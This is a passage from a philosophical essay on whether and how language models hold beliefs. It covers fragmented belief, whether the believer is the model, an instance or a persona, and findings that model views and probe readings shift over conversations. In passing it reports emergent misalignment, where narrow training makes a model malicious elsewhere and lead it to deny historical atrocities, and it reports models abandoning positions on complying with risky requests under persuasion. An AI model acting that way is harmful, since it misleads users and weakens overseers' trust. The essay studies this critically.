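A fragmented thinker and one with uncoordinated thoughts both fail to combine two pieces of information, but for different reasons. Lewis takes Nassau Street to be the same street whether he is walking along it or thinking about it on the train, so his thoughts about it are coordinated. If someone asked him to draw a plan of Princeton, he could discover his mistake by reflection alone, whereas the stargazer and Pierre can't discover theirs that way.

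A fragmented thinker needs a reminder, while a thinker with uncoordinated thoughts needs to learn that two things are one. Balesni and colleagues' models couldn't immediately say where Russ's spouse was born, but they usually could after writing down that she was Hay. Writing that down told them nothing new about who Hay was, so their failure may be closer to the power-cut case than to the stargazer's, even though they didn't at first combine their two memories.

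We could test whether a model connects London and Londres by giving it one fact under each name in a single prompt and asking a question that needs both facts. If it answers correctly only after we add that Londres is London, it probably hadn't connected the names. If it answers correctly without that help, it has connected them at least in that context, though its weights may still hold separate records for each name.

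Fragmentation also affects how we count beliefs. Lewis's belief that the street and the railway are parallel is on both of his maps, but it is natural to count it once, because its content is the same on both and he takes it to be about the same street and railway. Lucille has one belief about Gretl's name, which some questions don't bring to mind. A model that answers correctly under only one of a city's names may also have one belief that only some questions elicit.

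### Whose belief is it?

Lucille's maps all belong to one believer, Lucille, but when thousands of conversations run on the same weights, it is less clear who the believer is. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the main candidates and add two of their own, both based on *personas*, the characters that models adopt.

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
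| Model | The architecture and weights | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| Physical instance | The hardware running the model | One conversation can move between servers, and one server can handle many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | A company's software may switch to a different model partway through |
| Thread | A series of virtual instances that take over the same conversation | A new model replaces the old one's internal states |
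| Instance-persona | The part of a conversation in which one persona is active | It can begin with another persona's memories |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms in a model that produce a persona in any conversation | Its conversations share no memories |

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues for threads. He is looking for something that actually processes what the user writes, lasts through the conversation, and has reasonably coherent beliefs and desires. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) start from interpretationism. They look for something whose behavior we can predict by attributing a simple, coherent set of beliefs and desires to it, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. A whole model behaves too inconsistently for this, so they attribute beliefs to instances.

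Beckmann and Butlin prefer virtual instances to threads because of what happens when the model changes partway through a conversation. A model saves activations for each token it processes, and its attention heads use them later. A different model can't use these activations, so it has to process the conversation again and compute its own. For example, researchers found that a Claude model had already planned "rabbit" as a rhyme before it began the line ending in that word. If another model took over after the line's first two words, "His hunger", it might plan a different ending, such as "habit".

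The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step with the next, and that these are too little to make up a persisting thinker. Keeling and Street (2026) call this view illusionism. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the saved activations connect the steps far more richly. In Llama 3 70B, they count 64,000 links from the first 100 tokens to the next one, counting 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers.

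The same model can rebuild almost exactly the same activations from the transcript, so the number of links doesn't settle the matter, but this rebuilding does help us count beliefs. If a conversation moves to another server, the model can rebuild its representation that the user's sister lives in Lisbon, with the same content and connections. We can treat this as one belief that was briefly interrupted. A different model taking over the conversation may represent the same fact but connect it differently with everything else.

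### Reasoning about one case five times

In a branching experiment, Smolin and Wilder found that a model's stated probability depends partly on how it happens to reason. The experiment also shows how far instances of one model agree. For 30 cases in each setting, they sampled five separate pieces of reasoning per case and asked for a probability several times after each, collecting 750 answers per model in each setting. They didn't ask for a number in the reasoning itself, so answers that followed the same piece of reasoning didn't necessarily share a stated conclusion.

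They then calculated what share of the variation in the answers about a case came from differences between the branches:

share = variance between branches / (variance between branches + variance within branches)

Suppose one branch of reasoning leads to answers of 30% and 50%, and another leads to 50% and 70%. The branch averages are 40% and 60%, each 10 points from the overall average of 50%, so the variance between branches is 10² = 100. Each answer is also 10 points from its branch's average, so the variance within branches is 100 too, and each accounts for half of the total. Smolin and Wilder found about the same split for Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

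Answers from one branch usually helped predict another branch's decisions about the same case, but they generally predicted decisions in their own branch better. This suggests that the weights give instances similar starting points, and that each instance's opinion then forms separately as it reasons.

People can also reach different conclusions when they think about a question twice. But a person usually remembers the earlier conclusion and can revise it, whereas no instance of a model has access to the others. For difficult questions, it therefore makes more sense to attribute a definite degree of belief to an instance than to the model. The distinction matters less for facts like the capital of France, because we expect the instances of a capable model to agree on them.

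### Changing views during a conversation

Instances can also change their positions as a conversation gets longer. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them a task, and then asked the question again. In one task, two models debated moral dilemmas or whether to comply with risky requests. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political figures before answering again on topics such as gun control. The researchers also had models choose between actions that implied a position. The table gives the percentage of positions that changed.

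| Model | Stated view, after debate | Action, after debate | Stated view, after reading | Action, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |

Grok 4, which took part only in the reading and research tasks, changed 27.2% of its stated views after reading. When one model tried to persuade GPT-5 by giving it information, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its stated views. Stated views mostly changed in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

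Several newer versions of these models have since come out, so the percentages may be different now. Some answers might also have changed if the researchers had just asked the same question twice. And a believer should respond to good arguments, so changing one's mind isn't a sign of having no beliefs. But if a person reversed more than half of their moral judgments in ten rounds of discussion, we would suspect that they hadn't held firm views on those questions.

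The clearest difference from people is that a model persuaded to change its view in one conversation starts the next with its original view, unless the system saves a memory of the exchange. A person who loses an argument usually still remembers it the next day. Other instances of the model may also be defending the original view while this one abandons it.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for similar changes inside a model. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to simple questions. Some training examples included an instruction to answer wrongly because it was "opposite day", so the probe couldn't rely on which answer the model was expected to give. They then replayed a conversation in which an AI comes to describe itself as conscious. At the start,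 the probe classified "no" as the factual answer to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", meaning subjective experiences, but by the end it classified "yes" as factual. Its readings for basic science questions hardly changed.

The effect was similar whether Gemma had produced its side of the conversation or another model had written the script, but it was much weaker when the text was clearly a science-fiction story. When two AIs in the script argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings swung back and forth. Someone who reads out both sides of a debate doesn't change their mind with every speech, so the probe may have detected what the current speaker was committed to rather than what the model itself accepted.

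### A character's beliefs

If a model represents different things as true when it speaks as different characters, the beliefs might belong to the characters. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable, recognisable set of dispositions that we can interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs and values. Some of their evidence comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious in unrelated conversations. They think the training activates a character that the model could already produce.

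They also experimented on a conversation in which Qwen3-32B had come to describe itself as conscious. When they asked it ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then kept the text the same but shifted the saved activations from its earlier replies towards the usual assistant character. After this change, it called itself a language model all ten times. Its account of itself therefore depended on states carried forward from its earlier replies.

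A model can play a character without changing this deeply. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. They used a truth probe to score false claims the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. On the probe's scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. For comparison, they trained another copy of Llama to be emergently misaligned and tested it on other falsehoods, including denials of historical atrocities.

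| Type of training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim when challenged | Used the claim in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the deeper character training, the model was first rewarded for answers that fitted a written description of the character, then trained on descriptions of itself as that character. We can't compare the last row directly with the others because its claims were different. But the first two rows suggest that a model can play Darwin much as an actor does, without accepting what Darwin believed, and that more thorough training starts to change this.

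Lampinen and colleagues found large changes in what a model represented as true, while Sturgeon and colleagues found that merely instructing a model to play a character barely affected this. These results are hard to reconcile. The two groups used different models, topics and probes, and Lampinen and colleagues' conversations had several turns. Running both tests on one model, with the same claims, as a conversation gradually turns into role-play would help explain the difference.

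### Instances that never exchange information

Suppose one user tells a model that London's port has closed, and another user, in a separate conversation, tells it that the port has expanded. If the believer is an instance, two believers disagree. If the believer is the model or a persona within it, a single believer seems to accept a contradiction. Beckmann and Butlin don't think this rules out the model-persona view. They compare the two conversations to branches from one starting point, and suggest that it is no stranger for branches to disagree than for a person to believe different things at different times.

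Lewis could put his maps side by side and notice the conflict, but neither instance can find out what the other has heard. An access table with a row for each conversation would be the trivial kind that Elga and Rayo warned against. Because neither instance can combine its thoughts with the other's, the two states about the port aren't coordinated in either sense of the word, even though both are about London.

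Both instances share what the model learned in training. If the developers changed what the weights store about London, both instances' answers about the Thames could change together. We can therefore still credit the model with one standing belief about the Thames, even though each instance has its own belief about the port.

Instances can become coordinated if something connects them, such as a shared memory or a program that passes messages between them. A system that connects them also needs to record who each name refers to. Otherwise, if two users each mention a colleague called Jamie, copying both remarks into one file could lead the system to treat two people as one.

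### Weaker notions of belief

We can discuss much of this without deciding whether models really believe anything. Chalmers says a system has a *quasi-belief* if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the corresponding belief. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term. If we say that a model quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux, we predict which commands it will use and leave open whether it also has a genuine belief.

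Schwitzgebel argues in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* that what someone believes depends entirely on their actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience, however their brain is organised. He uses the term belief\* for a version that depends on behaviour alone. A model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so, rarely denies it, and uses it to reach other conclusions. For example, when a user suggested that Nice was the capital, GPT-4 disagreed, and it treated Paris as the capital when recommending places to visit. Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk and say that models believe things.

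Two models that behave identically have the same quasi-beliefs and beliefs\*, even if one stores a fact once and the other stores it twice, so we can't use either term to count belief-like states.

Shanahan is more cautious about ordinary psychological words. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he worries that "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage us to see these systems as more like us than they are, and he recommends repeatedly reminding ourselves how they work. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), he follows Wittgenstein in describing how people use such words instead of looking for a hidden essence behind them. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he also suggests that what a model's "I" refers to may vary with the context. The same could be true of "the model" in "the model believes", which may refer to the weights when we discuss Paris and to one instance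 when we discuss a user's sister.

Knowing how a system works doesn't by itself rule out beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that explaining a model's output by next-token prediction competes with explaining it by belief only if the two explanations can't both be true. We can explain a person's action by the firing of neurons and also by what the person believed. The belief explanation may also be more informative, because it lets us predict what the system will do in other situations. They accept that some explanations do compete. For example, if a model has learned to describe conscious experiences from people's descriptions, we may not need to suppose that it has any.

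We shouldn't assume that every feature of human belief is essential to belief. People often feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts them, but it would be odd to deny that someone had beliefs just because they never felt this. Similarly, a person with severe amnesia may change their mind during a conversation and forget it an hour later, yet we don't doubt that they had a belief in the meantime. So a model instance's short memory isn't a good reason to deny that it has beliefs. Human cases are less helpful for deciding whether thousands of simultaneous conversations have one believer or many, because nobody has ever held two separate conversations at once without either affecting the other.
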